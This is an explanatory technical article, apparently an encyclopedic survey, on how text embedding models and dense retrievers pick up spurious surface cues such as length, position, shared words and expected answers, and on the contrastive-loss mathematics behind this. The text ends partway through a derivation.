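# Spurious correlations in text embeddings and the methods that try to remove them

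## What is a text embedding, and when is a feature of it spurious?

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a piece of text so that other programs can compare texts by arithmetic. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a query, and classifiers use them to sort reviews, messages or articles into categories. Both work from the vectors alone, without access to the words. Ideally, texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, but the vectors also reflect a text's length, vocabulary, polish and origin. If one of these properties correlated with the right answer in the training data, a model may keep relying on it where the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call this relying on a spurious correlation. Some of the corrections they have proposed rescale the whole set of embeddings, while others remove one known property.

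Google's current embedding model, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows how the traces enter an embedding. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then computes a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding tokens. The model averages these vectors, and a final linear map turns the average into 3,072 numbers. Every token contributes to the average, including those in filler and turns of phrase, and no step separates a text's meaning from its wording.

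### From vectors to a ranking

A dense retriever is a search model that embeds queries and documents separately and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues built an influential early one in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). They cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, ran each passage through an encoder once, and stored the resulting vectors in an index. A second encoder embeds each question, and the system returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) with the question's vector. Many later models use the cosine instead, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one.

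A network that took the question and the passage together as input could assess the match more precisely, but it would have to run 21 million times per question. Encoding them separately avoids this, but each passage's vector is then computed before the question is known, so whatever the passage's style contributes to the vector is there for every query.

The older alternative is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and learns nothing from relevance labels:

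$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\text{length of }d}{\text{average length}}\right)+f}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in the document, and idf is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly the score levels off as the word is repeated. With $k_1=0.9$, in a document of average length, one occurrence gives 53% of the word's maximum score, two give 69% and ten give 92%. The constant $b$ sets how strongly BM25 penalizes long documents. BM25 therefore responds to surface properties too, but anyone can see how much length counts and change it. In a dense retriever, nobody chose the weight given to length, and it is spread across the network's parameters.

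A dense retriever can match a question to a passage that expresses the same meaning in different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage about the "villain" Sauron answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On another dataset, SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the dense retriever's 63.2%. They suspected two causes. SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions with the passage in front of them, so the two share many words, and the data came from only about 500 articles. The first matters here because the reliability of a surface cue such as shared words depends on how people made the dataset.

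### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training teaches the encoders which vectors to put close together. Each training example has a query $q$, a matching document $d^+$ (the positive) and several non-matching documents $d^-_j$ (the negatives). The usual loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(q,d^-_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, is a constant. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the positive when it has to pick it out of the line-up. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and training adjusts the encoders to bring it there. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named the loss InfoNCE.

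A low temperature makes the loss sensitive to very small differences in cosine similarity. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), which describes a recent family of text encoders, uses $\tau=0.02$. With a single negative, if the positive's cosine is higher by 0.2, the loss is practically zero and there is nothing left to learn from the pair. If it is higher by only 0.01, the positive gets a probability of 62% and the loss is 0.47. The encoder can then reduce the loss substantially by learning any property that widens the gap by another 0.01.

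The loss also rewards features that predict which documents are positives, whether or not those features help answer the query. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that, when negatives are drawn at random from a pool, the optimal value of $e^{s/\tau}$ is proportional to $p(d\mid q)/p(d)$, the ratio of how often a document is the positive for this query to how often it appears in the pool. If documents with a certain tone are over-represented among the positives, the optimal score rises with that tone.

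Positives are either passages that annotators marked as relevant or, where a dataset has only questions and answers, passages that researchers picked by rule. For three of their five datasets, Karpukhin and colleagues picked the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer. Most negatives are simply assumed to be irrelevant, since nobody labels millions of documents as irrelevant. The negatives that take the least extra computation are "in-batch": when 128 questions are processed together, each question's positive is also used as a negative for the other 127. Karpukhin and colleagues also added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer.

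An unlabelled document that looks relevant may well be relevant, so using it as a hard negative is risky. To reduce this risk, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers models that search images of document pages, keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. *Giga-Embeddings* instead takes negatives from a fixed range of ranks. Both methods select negatives by score, without anyone checking that the selected documents fail to answer the query.

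### Causal and spurious features

Suppose someone searches for "how to treat a minor burn". One passage in the collection answers the query in plain words: "Put it under cool running water for 20 min. No ice." Another, more polished passage begins "Few injuries are as familiar as the burn, a companion of humankind since the first hearth", and continues for two paragraphs without saying what to do.

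A causal feature is a property that helps determine the right answer, so changing it can change the answer. If the instruction about water were deleted, the plain passage would no longer be relevant. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. If the plain passage were rewritten in elegant prose and kept the instruction, it would be exactly as relevant. But if most of the relevant passages in the training data happened to be well written, a retriever could still learn to score well-written passages higher, and it would then rank the wrong passage first.

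Most machine-learning papers use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to hold on new data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) starts from the same intuition. In 104 papers, the reason was that the feature is irrelevant to the task.

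A feature can be spurious under one of these definitions and not under another. Bell and Wang point out that the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite reliably although neither causes the other. Similarly, if people who know about burns also tend to write well, polish could predict which passages are helpful in every new collection and still not be what helps someone with a burnt hand. For search, the causal definition seems better, partly because text allows a direct test. Bell and Wang note that researchers with a fixed dataset usually cannot intervene on it, but a passage is easy to rewrite. It is harder to change only one feature, since polishing a text tends to make it longer and bring in new words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) also classes some features, such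 as the word "not", as necessary for the right answer but not sufficient.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. To find out who wrote the polished passage, a model should use its phrasing and ignore the fact that it is about burns. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, illustrate the error with a model that attributes a text to Arthur Conan Doyle because it is detective fiction. Their method starts from the same kind of contrastive loss as a search engine's. For a given text, the positives are other texts by the same author, and the hard negatives are texts by other authors that share many of its words.

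Models built for one of these tasks do badly at the other. On *STEB*, a benchmark for embeddings of writing style (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest general-purpose models, scored 34.7 out of 100, against 50.8 for the best style model. Qwen's vectors still contain information about style, even though the similarity between them does not follow it closely. In one part of the benchmark, a linear classifier used the vectors to predict which of five equally common bins each linguistic feature fell into. With Qwen's embeddings it was right 43% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.

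Content is just as hard to keep out of author identification. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a classifier meant to recognise style was right on 53.2% of real abstracts. It was still right on 31.0% of abstracts that a language model had generated in a neutral style from the same outlines, which is far above chance. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, who works on the topics of 34 recent papers. The model named a co-author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and for 53% when given the title and abstract. The second figure overstates how well topic alone identifies an author, because an abstract also shows how its authors write.

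### Measuring the reliance

The standard score for search is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Each relevant document at rank $i$ contributes its relevance grade divided by $\log_2(i+1)$ (some versions use $2^{\text{grade}}-1$ instead of the grade), and the total is divided by the total for the best possible ordering. When only one document is relevant, rank 1 gives 1.0, rank 2 gives 0.63, rank 3 gives 0.5, and anything below rank 10 gives 0. A retriever that puts the polished burn passage first and the plain one second therefore scores 0.63 on that query. Published scores are averages over many queries, so a consistent preference for polished text can go unnoticed if it changes the order for only a few of them.

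For classifiers there is a more pointed measure. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, gives every example a label and a spurious attribute and treats each combination of the two as a group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Imagine 1,000 passages about burns, which a classifier has to sort into those that say what to do and those that do not:

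| | Says what to do | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 450 | 50 |
| Plain | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that uses only polish to predict whether a passage helps is right on 900 of the 1,000 passages, an accuracy of 90%. It mislabels every plain passage that helps and every polished passage that doesn't, so its worst-group accuracy is 0.

An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source, domain or mixture than the training data. If the test collection has 250 passages in each cell, the same classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, which is chance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) simulate this shift in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, where the attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test.

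A drop in performance on unfamiliar data is harder to interpret with real text. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) compares 33 retrievers on familiar and unfamiliar collections. TAS-B, a dense retriever trained on web search queries, scored 0.704 in NDCG@10 on a test of the same kind, while BM25 scored 0.512. Both scored 0.427 on BEIR, a set of 14 public datasets from other domains. Spurious features could explain why TAS-B lost its lead, but so could unfamiliar vocabulary or different criteria for relevance. One checkpoint in the comparison had also trained on BEIR, so BEIR was not out of distribution for that model.

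Covariance describes how two quantities vary together. Code "says what to do" as +1 and "does not" as −1, and code polished and plain the same way. In the table above the covariance of the two codes is 0.8; in the balanced collection it is 0. The covariance matrix of a set of embeddings holds the same kind of number for every pair of dimensions, with each dimension's own variance on the diagonal. Suppose one dimension carries the first code and another carries five times the polish code, the scale that Holstege and colleagues give the spurious feature in their simulation. The matrix is then

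$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\4&25\end{pmatrix}$$

and nearly all the spread in the embeddings comes from polish. Real embeddings are often lopsided in this way (the term is anisotropy), and whitening is a linear transformation that evens the spread out.

### Retrieval and classification

Evidence about these corrections comes from two settings, retrieval and classification. In retrieval, a model ranks documents for a query by comparing vectors directly. In classification, researchers usually leave the embedding model unchanged and use labelled examples to fit a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its vectors. A model that does well in one setting may not do equally well in the other. On a multilingual benchmark, Shanbhogue and colleagues report retrieval scores of 70.0 for Gemini Embedding 2 and 64.0 for a competitor, voyage-3.5. The classification scores are 73.1 and 58.5, a gap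 more than twice as wide.

The same correction can also affect a probe and a retriever differently. If one dimension of every embedding is multiplied by five, a probe can divide its weight on that dimension by five and make the same predictions as before, although the fitting procedure may produce different weights. A retriever that ranks by dot product has no weight to adjust. Because both the query's and the document's values grow fivefold, that dimension contributes 25 times as much to the dot product, which can change the ranking.

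A probe also has one fixed task, so a property that is spurious for it is spurious every time. In search, whether a property is spurious depends on the query. Writing quality doesn't matter to someone searching for help with a burnt hand, but someone else may want a well-written essay on the history of burns, and removing style from every vector makes that essay harder to find.

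## Which surface properties of text do embedding models respond to?

The most direct way to test whether a retriever responds to a surface property is to change only that property in a document and compare the two versions' scores for the same query. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* for brevity, early position, repetition and literal match. They also measured how much the score depends on whether the document contains the answer. The surface property often had a more reliable effect than the presence of the answer.

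Their documents come from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked relations such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns the first two items into a question, "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", and the third is the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues kept questions for which exactly one sentence in the article contains both the subject and the answer. They could then move this evidence sentence, isolate it or replace it, and they built 250 pairs of documents for each test:

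| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Evidence sentence, then filler | Another sentence about the subject, without the answer, then the same filler |
| Position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence, then filler |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two more that name the subject | Evidence sentence and two that do not |
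| Literal match | Subject's name in the same form as in the query | A longer form of the name |

Filler means sentences from the same article that mention neither the subject nor the answer. For each test they computed a paired t-statistic,

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average score of the first document minus that of the second, $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, chance alone rarely produces a value beyond ±1.97.

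All six retrievers scored the first document higher in the four surface tests. For literal match, $t$ was 14.4 for Contriever-MSMARCO, a retriever trained on web search queries, and 16.6 for Dragon+, one of the strongest of the six. The two Dragon models were also the best at scoring the document with the answer higher. The original Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, on average scored the document *without* the answer higher.

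*Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four surface tests with 200 pairs each and found a significant effect in 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and property. The average size of $t$ was 15.6 for brevity, 8.9 for literal match, 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition. Dividing by $\sqrt{200}$ gives the mean score difference in standard deviations, which is 1.1 for brevity and 0.37 for position. If the differences follow a bell curve, a retriever with those values scores the shorter document higher in about 86% of pairs and the document with the earlier answer higher in about 64%.

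A lower $t$ does not always mean a less sensitive retriever. When Goyal and colleagues had a language model reword the queries, the average $t$ fell by 54%, but the correlation between a document's score and the position of the answer rose by 373%, and the correlation with repetition rose by 112%. They conclude that rewording made the scores noisier, which increased $s$ and so lowered $t$.

Fayyaz and colleagues then built pairs of documents in which several surface properties favored the document without the answer. In one pair, for the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the document without the answer gives the title twice and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The other document contains the sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, placed between two copies of the same four sentences about a Nigerian town. The six retrievers scored the document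 with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of such pairs. The figure was 7.6% for ColBERT, which stores a vector for every token instead of one per document, and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, which is built on a language model with 8 billion parameters.

This test is deliberately extreme. Eight of the nine sentences in the second document are about something else, and BM25 would probably favour the first document too, since it is short and repeats the title. In ordinary searches, the properties are less likely to all favour the same document. Among 60 retrieval errors that Fayyaz and colleagues examined by hand, a long document contributed to 33, literal matching to 11 and position to only 2.

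The choice of document strongly affects accuracy when a language model answers from it. Given the document with the answer, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. Given the short document without the answer, both did about as badly as with no document. Fayyaz and colleagues also added a false sentence to the short document, such as one naming Electronic Arts as the publisher. Five of the six retrievers scored this version above the true evidence every time, and the language models' accuracy fell 34% below their accuracy with no document. The models were given only one document in this experiment, but search systems usually pass on several, so the harm in practice may be smaller.

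Apart from ReasonIR-8B, these retrievers date from before 2024, and most are about the size of BERT-base, Google's 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. Many current embedding models start from language models with billions of parameters. Newer measurements suggest that larger models are less sensitive to position, at least within one family of models. Size seems to have little effect on the losses on long documents or the dependence on quoted words, and it does not weaken a preference for answers the model already expects.

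### Length

Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that shorter documents score higher because a retriever has to fit each document into one vector. Suppose that vector is the average of $n$ sentence vectors of equal length, all orthogonal to each other. One sentence answers the query and has cosine $c$ with it, and the others are orthogonal to the query. The cosine between the query and the whole document is then $c/\sqrt{n}$, so a relevant sentence in a nine-sentence document gets a third of the score it would get alone. In real encoders, each token's vector already depends on its surroundings, and many BERT-based retrievers use the vector of a special token at the start instead of an average, but one vector still has to represent the whole document. The explanation is plausible, but Fayyaz and colleagues did not test it separately.

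The query also contributes to the effect. Goyal and colleagues replaced each query with a passage in which a language model imagined an answer. With the documents unchanged, $t$ for brevity fell from 15.6 to 11.1, and the correlation between score and length fell by 56%. Short queries may resemble short documents in form, or the imagined passages may touch on more of what long documents cover.

Longer texts can also get similarity scores that are too high. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) used contrastive training to fit a small encoder to pairs of Quora questions, which average 14 tokens. They then repeated texts 100 times, which adds length but no meaning. The cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Before the contrastive training, repeating texts tended to lower their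 similarity.

They trace the increase to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each token contributes to the others. The special token at the start takes up some of the attention but does not repeat with the text. If a token $i$ gets weight $l_i$ in the original and the start token gets $l_c$, the share of attention going to all copies of $i$ after $m$ repetitions is

$$\frac{l_i}{\sum_n l_n-\frac{m-1}{m}\,l_c}$$

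If the start token gets 40% of the attention and the most important word gets 30%, repeating the text 100 times raises that word's total share to about 50%. Every word's share grows by the same factor, so the words that already had the most attention gain the most in absolute terms, and the text's token vectors move closer together. The derivation ignores information about word order, which Xiao and colleagues argue matters little after contrastive training.

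Xiao and colleagues also found that the trained encoder's embeddings spread out evenly only for texts of the lengths it was trained on. It is therefore too simple to say that embedding models generally prefer short text. They also cite earlier findings that retrievers trained with dot-product similarity and those trained with cosine similarity have opposite length preferences.

Current models still do much worse on long documents. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten embedding models on 310 datasets in ten languages, where each query has one relevant document and the answer's position in it is known. The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 62.9 (NDCG@10 times 100) on queries whose relevant document has up to 512 tokens, and 43.3 when that document has more than 1,536. The 4-billion version drops from 71.6 to 51.0 and the 8-billion version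 from 72.7 to 53.9. The larger models score higher throughout, but all three lose 19 to 21 points. Some of this loss may come from harder questions and not from length itself.

KaLM-Embedding-12B, an even larger model, drops from 74.0 to 27.7. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's training on mostly short inputs, which agrees with what Xiao and colleagues found on a much smaller scale.

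Length can also distort studies of other properties. Source bias is the tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text, and in a widely used benchmark for it, the machine-written versions are usually shorter. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) therefore examines whether length alone could explain the preference.

### Position

Long documents also leave more room for position to matter. Zeng and colleagues divide each document into 20 equal parts and compute a retriever's average score separately for answers in each part. Their position sensitivity index is

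$$\text{PSI}=1-\frac{\text{lowest of the 20 scores}}{\text{highest of the 20 scores}}$$

so a value of 0.34 means that the retriever does 34% worse at the least favourable position than at the most favourable one.

| Model | Up to 512 tokens | 513–1,024 | 1,025–1,536 | 1,537–2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
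| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models are less sensitive at every document length. The improvement is smaller when the queries and documents are in different languages, with the index falling from 0.51 to 0.45 for the longest documents. Across all ten models, Zeng and colleagues find no clear link between sensitivity and size or architecture, and two models of about the same size can differ widely, as the last two rows show. Most models do best when the answer comes early, but NV-Embed-v2 does best when it comes late.

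A low index is a good sign only if the scores are also high. For some models the index falls again for the longest documents, probably because those models do badly wherever the answer is. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) finds that when a document joins several texts, the first text dominates the embedding, and the language of each text also has an effect.

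If architecture doesn't explain the preference for early answers, training data might. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested this by controlling where the answers were. They had GPT-4o-mini write questions answered by only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article. They kept a question only if three other models, which read the question and the text together, all scored the intended part clearly highest. They then trained eight language models as retrievers on about 41,000 examples each, using four versions of the data: evidence always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly.

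All eight models did best when the evidence was in the same position as in their training data, even though models such as BERT had previously leaned slightly towards the beginning and models such as Qwen3-0.6B towards the end. Training on evidence spread evenly across positions reduced position sensitivity by 56% to 87% without lowering overall quality. Qwen3-0.6B trained this way reached an average NDCG@10 of 0.655 on a test of short passages, compared with 0.546 to 0.626 for the three versions trained on evidence in a single position.

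The position of text within a document is a spurious feature. In MS MARCO, the collection of web search queries on which many retrievers train, the relevant text tends to come early in the document, but an answer's position doesn't affect whether it is correct.

### Shared words

Shared words are harder to classify, since a document that answers a query usually shares some words with it. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) found a way to identify such words from the vectors. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, and its last component turns a vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ram and colleagues applied this component to the vectors of the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built from BERT. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the most probable tokens included "justices" and "nine".

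Retrieval training made the tokens that a question shares with its relevant passage far more prominent in both vectors. After training, 63% of these shared tokens were among the 20 most probable tokens for the question's vector, and 53% were among the 20 most probable for the passage's vector. Before training, the figures were 16% and 8%. The encoder processes a passage without seeing any question, so it must have learned which of the passage's words people are likely to ask about.

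A retriever can depend too little on exact words as well as too much. For the question "Where was Michael Jack born?", one retriever missed the right passage, and "michael" ranked low among the words associated with that passage's vector, although the name is in its title. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia and found that it correlates with failures on questions about rare names. Adding word information back to the vectors raised the score of another retriever, MPNet, from 43.1 to 44.1 on BEIR. In the literal-match test of Fayyaz and colleagues, both forms of the name refer to the same person, but when someone looks up a stranger, a different spelling may well mean a different person.

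Embeddings built from large language models still respond to word overlap. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), embedding training reduces the problem, but pairs that share words and differ in meaning still get inflated similarity scores. *PTEB* (2025) uses language models to paraphrase the texts of 20 test datasets, which changes the words but is meant to keep the meaning, and the average score falls on 18 of them. Some of the decline may come from paraphrases that slightly altered the meaning. Small models can be robust to this paraphrasing.

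Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, measured the dependence more exactly by editing queries for classical Arabic poems. They compared BM25 with nine dense encoders on two collections, Fann or Flop and Diwan. For Fann or Flop, they wrote 244 queries as if half-remembering a poem, and a third of these quote at least three consecutive words. For Diwan, they wrote 258 abstract descriptions, which hardly ever quote. On Fann or Flop, BM25 placed the right poem in its top five for 74.6% of queries and Qwen3-Embedding-8B for 71.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Diwan, the figures were 39.2% for BM25 and 74.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

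The two collections differ in more than their queries, so Zouak and colleagues then changed only the wording of the queries. They added half a verse from the right poem to each Fann or Flop query that had no quotation. BM25 improved by 37.8 percentage points and found every poem. Qwen3-Embedding-8B improved by 23.2 points when the half-verse came from the opening of the poem, and by 12.8 when it came from the end. A member of the team also rewrote the quoted words in 79 other queries. BM25 fell by 35.4 points and the Qwen model by 19.0. By this measure, the Qwen model depends on wording about half as much as BM25, which uses only wording.

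Model size made little difference here. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B lost 22.8 points from the rewriting, not much more than the version 13 times its size. Both models also scored about 22 points higher on queries with quotations than on queries without them.

In another of their analyses, more capable encoders did depend less on word overlap, though only on one collection. Zouak and colleagues replaced the verses in the index with prose explanations written by a language model, which changed how many words each poem shared with its query. For each retriever, they then correlated the change in shared words with the change in how well it found the poem. On Diwan, the correlation was 0.61 for BM25, 0.37 for LaBSE (one of the weaker encoders), and 0.17 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Across the nine encoders on Diwan, those that found more poems depended less on overlap ($\rho=-0.73$), but Fann or Flop showed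 no such relationship.

With only nine encoders, the difference between the collections could be an accident. Capable encoders may also match by meaning when a query offers little else, and still use quoted words when it has them. A retriever should use those words when a reader remembers half a verse, because they are the best evidence available. Shared words are not the best evidence when a reader wants poems about a subject, such as greying hair. On 200 queries of this kind, a language model judged BM25's results the worst of all ten systems on both collections.

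### Expected answers

Embedding models also respond to cues other than length, position and wording. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that retrievers favour formal writing. Information about the world that a model learned in training can also affect its rankings, and larger models are no better in this respect.

Suppose a query asks where Marie Curie was born, and two passages are identical except that one says Warsaw and the other says Vienna. Both address the question, so a retriever that measures relevance should score them about equally. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) built such pairs from a database of facts. They used the word-prediction component of each retriever's underlying language model to measure how much more probable the recorded answer was than the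 alternative. They then checked whether this measure predicted the difference in the passages' retrieval scores.

The effect appeared in all eight retrievers, each tested on 1,000 pairs. The correlation was 0.21 for the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B and 0.47 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the Qwen models predict the next word and the older models fill in a missing one, but they give no evidence that the effect fades as models grow.

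In a harder test, the passage with the expected answer was about the wrong relation. For example, it might say that Curie had *worked* in Warsaw, while the other passage said that she was *born* in Vienna. The correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.30, but again positive for every retriever.

The expected answer in these pairs is usually the true one, so ranking it higher may not be a fault. Avigad and colleagues therefore also used questions with several correct answers. All the retrievers still tended to score passages with the answer the model had learned above passages with equally correct ones. A search for treatments for a disease may then return the best-known treatment first, even if the collection covers others just as well.

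## How does training on relevance labels teach a model these properties?

The positives and negatives in a retriever's training data may differ in polish, length or subject as well as in relevance. For the contrastive loss, we can calculate how much such a difference should shift the scores.

### The score that minimises the loss

Take one query and a line-up of documents, exactly one of which is the positive. Let $p_+(d\mid q)$ be the probability that training uses document $d$ as the positive for query $q$, and $p_-(d\mid q)$ the probability that it uses $d$ as a negative. If document $i$ is the positive, the probability of the whole line-up is $p_+(d_i\mid q)$ times $p_-(d_j\mid q)$ for each of the others. Bayes' rule compares these products across the candidates, and most of the factors cancel:

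$$P(i\text{ is the positive})=\frac{r(d_i)}{\sum_j r(d_j)},\qquad r(d)=\frac{p_+(d\mid q)}{p_-(d\mid q)}$$

The model's guess has the same form, with $e^{s(q,d)/\tau}$ in place of $r(d)$. The loss is lowest when the guess equals the true probability, so the best possible score is

$$\frac{s^*(q,d)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p_+(d\mid q)}{p_-(d\mid q)}+C(q)$$

Van den Oord and colleagues derived this for negatives from a random pool. Huang, Bi and colleagues extend it to hard negatives in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the loss does not determine $C(q)$. This hardly matters for search, because $C(q)$ adds the same amount to every document's score for a query. The result assumes unlimited data and a scoring function that can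 take any shape. A real retriever has neither, so it only approximates this score.

Suppose that 60% of the positives and 30% of the negatives are polished, and that within each group polish is independent of meaning. The ratio is then the product of a factor for meaning and a factor for polish, so its logarithm is the sum of two terms. The polish term is $\ln(0.60/0.30)=0.69$ for a polished document and $\ln(0.40/0.70)=-0.56$ for a plain one. If a polished and a plain document match the query equally well, their log ratios differ by 1.25, which corresponds to odds of 3.5 to 1 that the polished one is the positive. At the temperature of 0.02 mentioned earlier, a difference of 0.025 in cosine similarity produces this gap.

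This result depends on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that 70% of health texts and 20% of other texts are polished, in both groups, and that health texts make up 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The totals again come to 60% and 30%. But a polished health text is now no more likely to be a positive than a plain one, so a model that already takes the subject into account gains nothing from polish. The exact split, for meaning $m$ and surface properties $a$, is

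$$\ln\frac{p_+(m,a\mid q)}{p_-(m,a\mid q)}=\ln\frac{p_+(m\mid q)}{p_-(m\mid q)}+\ln\frac{p_+(a\mid q,m)}{p_-(a\mid q,m)}$$

The last term compares documents with the same meaning, and in the health example it is zero. Huang and colleagues simplify the right-hand side to

$$s^*(q,d)\approx\text{Score}_{\text{sem}}(q,m)+\text{Score}_{\text{art}}(q,a)$$

where the surface term no longer depends on meaning. They describe this as a first-order approximation. It leaves out interactions, such as polish marking the positives among medical texts but not among texts about programming.

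Real training data contains such differences, but the ones researchers have measured directly are modest. In MS MARCO, Huang and colleagues compared passages marked as relevant to at least one training query with the rest of the collection. The relevant passages' perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the wording more easily, was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Their words were also very slightly rarer. If perplexity followed bell curves of equal width in both groups, a passage one standard deviation more predictable than another would have an optimal score 0.21 higher, about a sixth of the gap in the polish example. These averages pool all subjects, so the caution from the health example applies here too.

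### A planted property

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, tested the mechanism with a property they controlled completely. A retriever might learn what they call a relevance prior, which is how likely a document is to be labelled relevant, judged from its content alone, without a query. A document with a low prior resembles those that annotators seldom mark as relevant, but it can still be relevant.

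They took 1,000 pairs of a query and a relevant document from LoTTE, a collection of Stack Exchange questions and answers, and added about 200,000 unjudged documents with similar topics and lengths. They then put the string "[X]" in front of a fraction $M$ of the relevant documents and $1-M$ of the unjudged ones, with $M$ set to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.5. They fine-tuned two small models, E5-small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each version, using in-batch negatives and seven hard negatives per query from BM25.

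Against unjudged negatives, with $M=0.9$, the formula gives the string a value of $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.2$ and its absence a value of $-2.2$, a gap of 4.4. The gap is zero at $M=0.5$ and grows without limit as $M$ approaches 1.0. In-batch negatives reduce the effect somewhat because they include other queries' relevant documents, which contain the string as often as the positives do.

For the test, half of the relevant documents carried the string, so it gave no information. Valentini and colleagues measured each document's findability, which is its average score over the queries to which it is relevant. The score for each query is one divided by the document's rank, or zero if the document is not in the top 100. For both models trained with $M$ at 0.9 or 1.0, relevant documents without the string were less findable than those with it, and the difference grew with $M$. The models trained at 0.5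 showed no such difference, and neither did BM25. Because only the string's frequency changed, this is evidence that the frequency caused the difference. However, the experiment is a best case for the mechanism, since real properties are seldom as clear-cut as a fixed string at the start of a document.

### Recovering the prior from real retrievers

In real training data nobody knows in advance what the annotators favoured. Valentini and colleagues therefore estimated the prior from the document vectors, using logistic regression:

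$$\hat P(R\mid d)=\sigma\left(w^\top\phi(d)+b\right)$$

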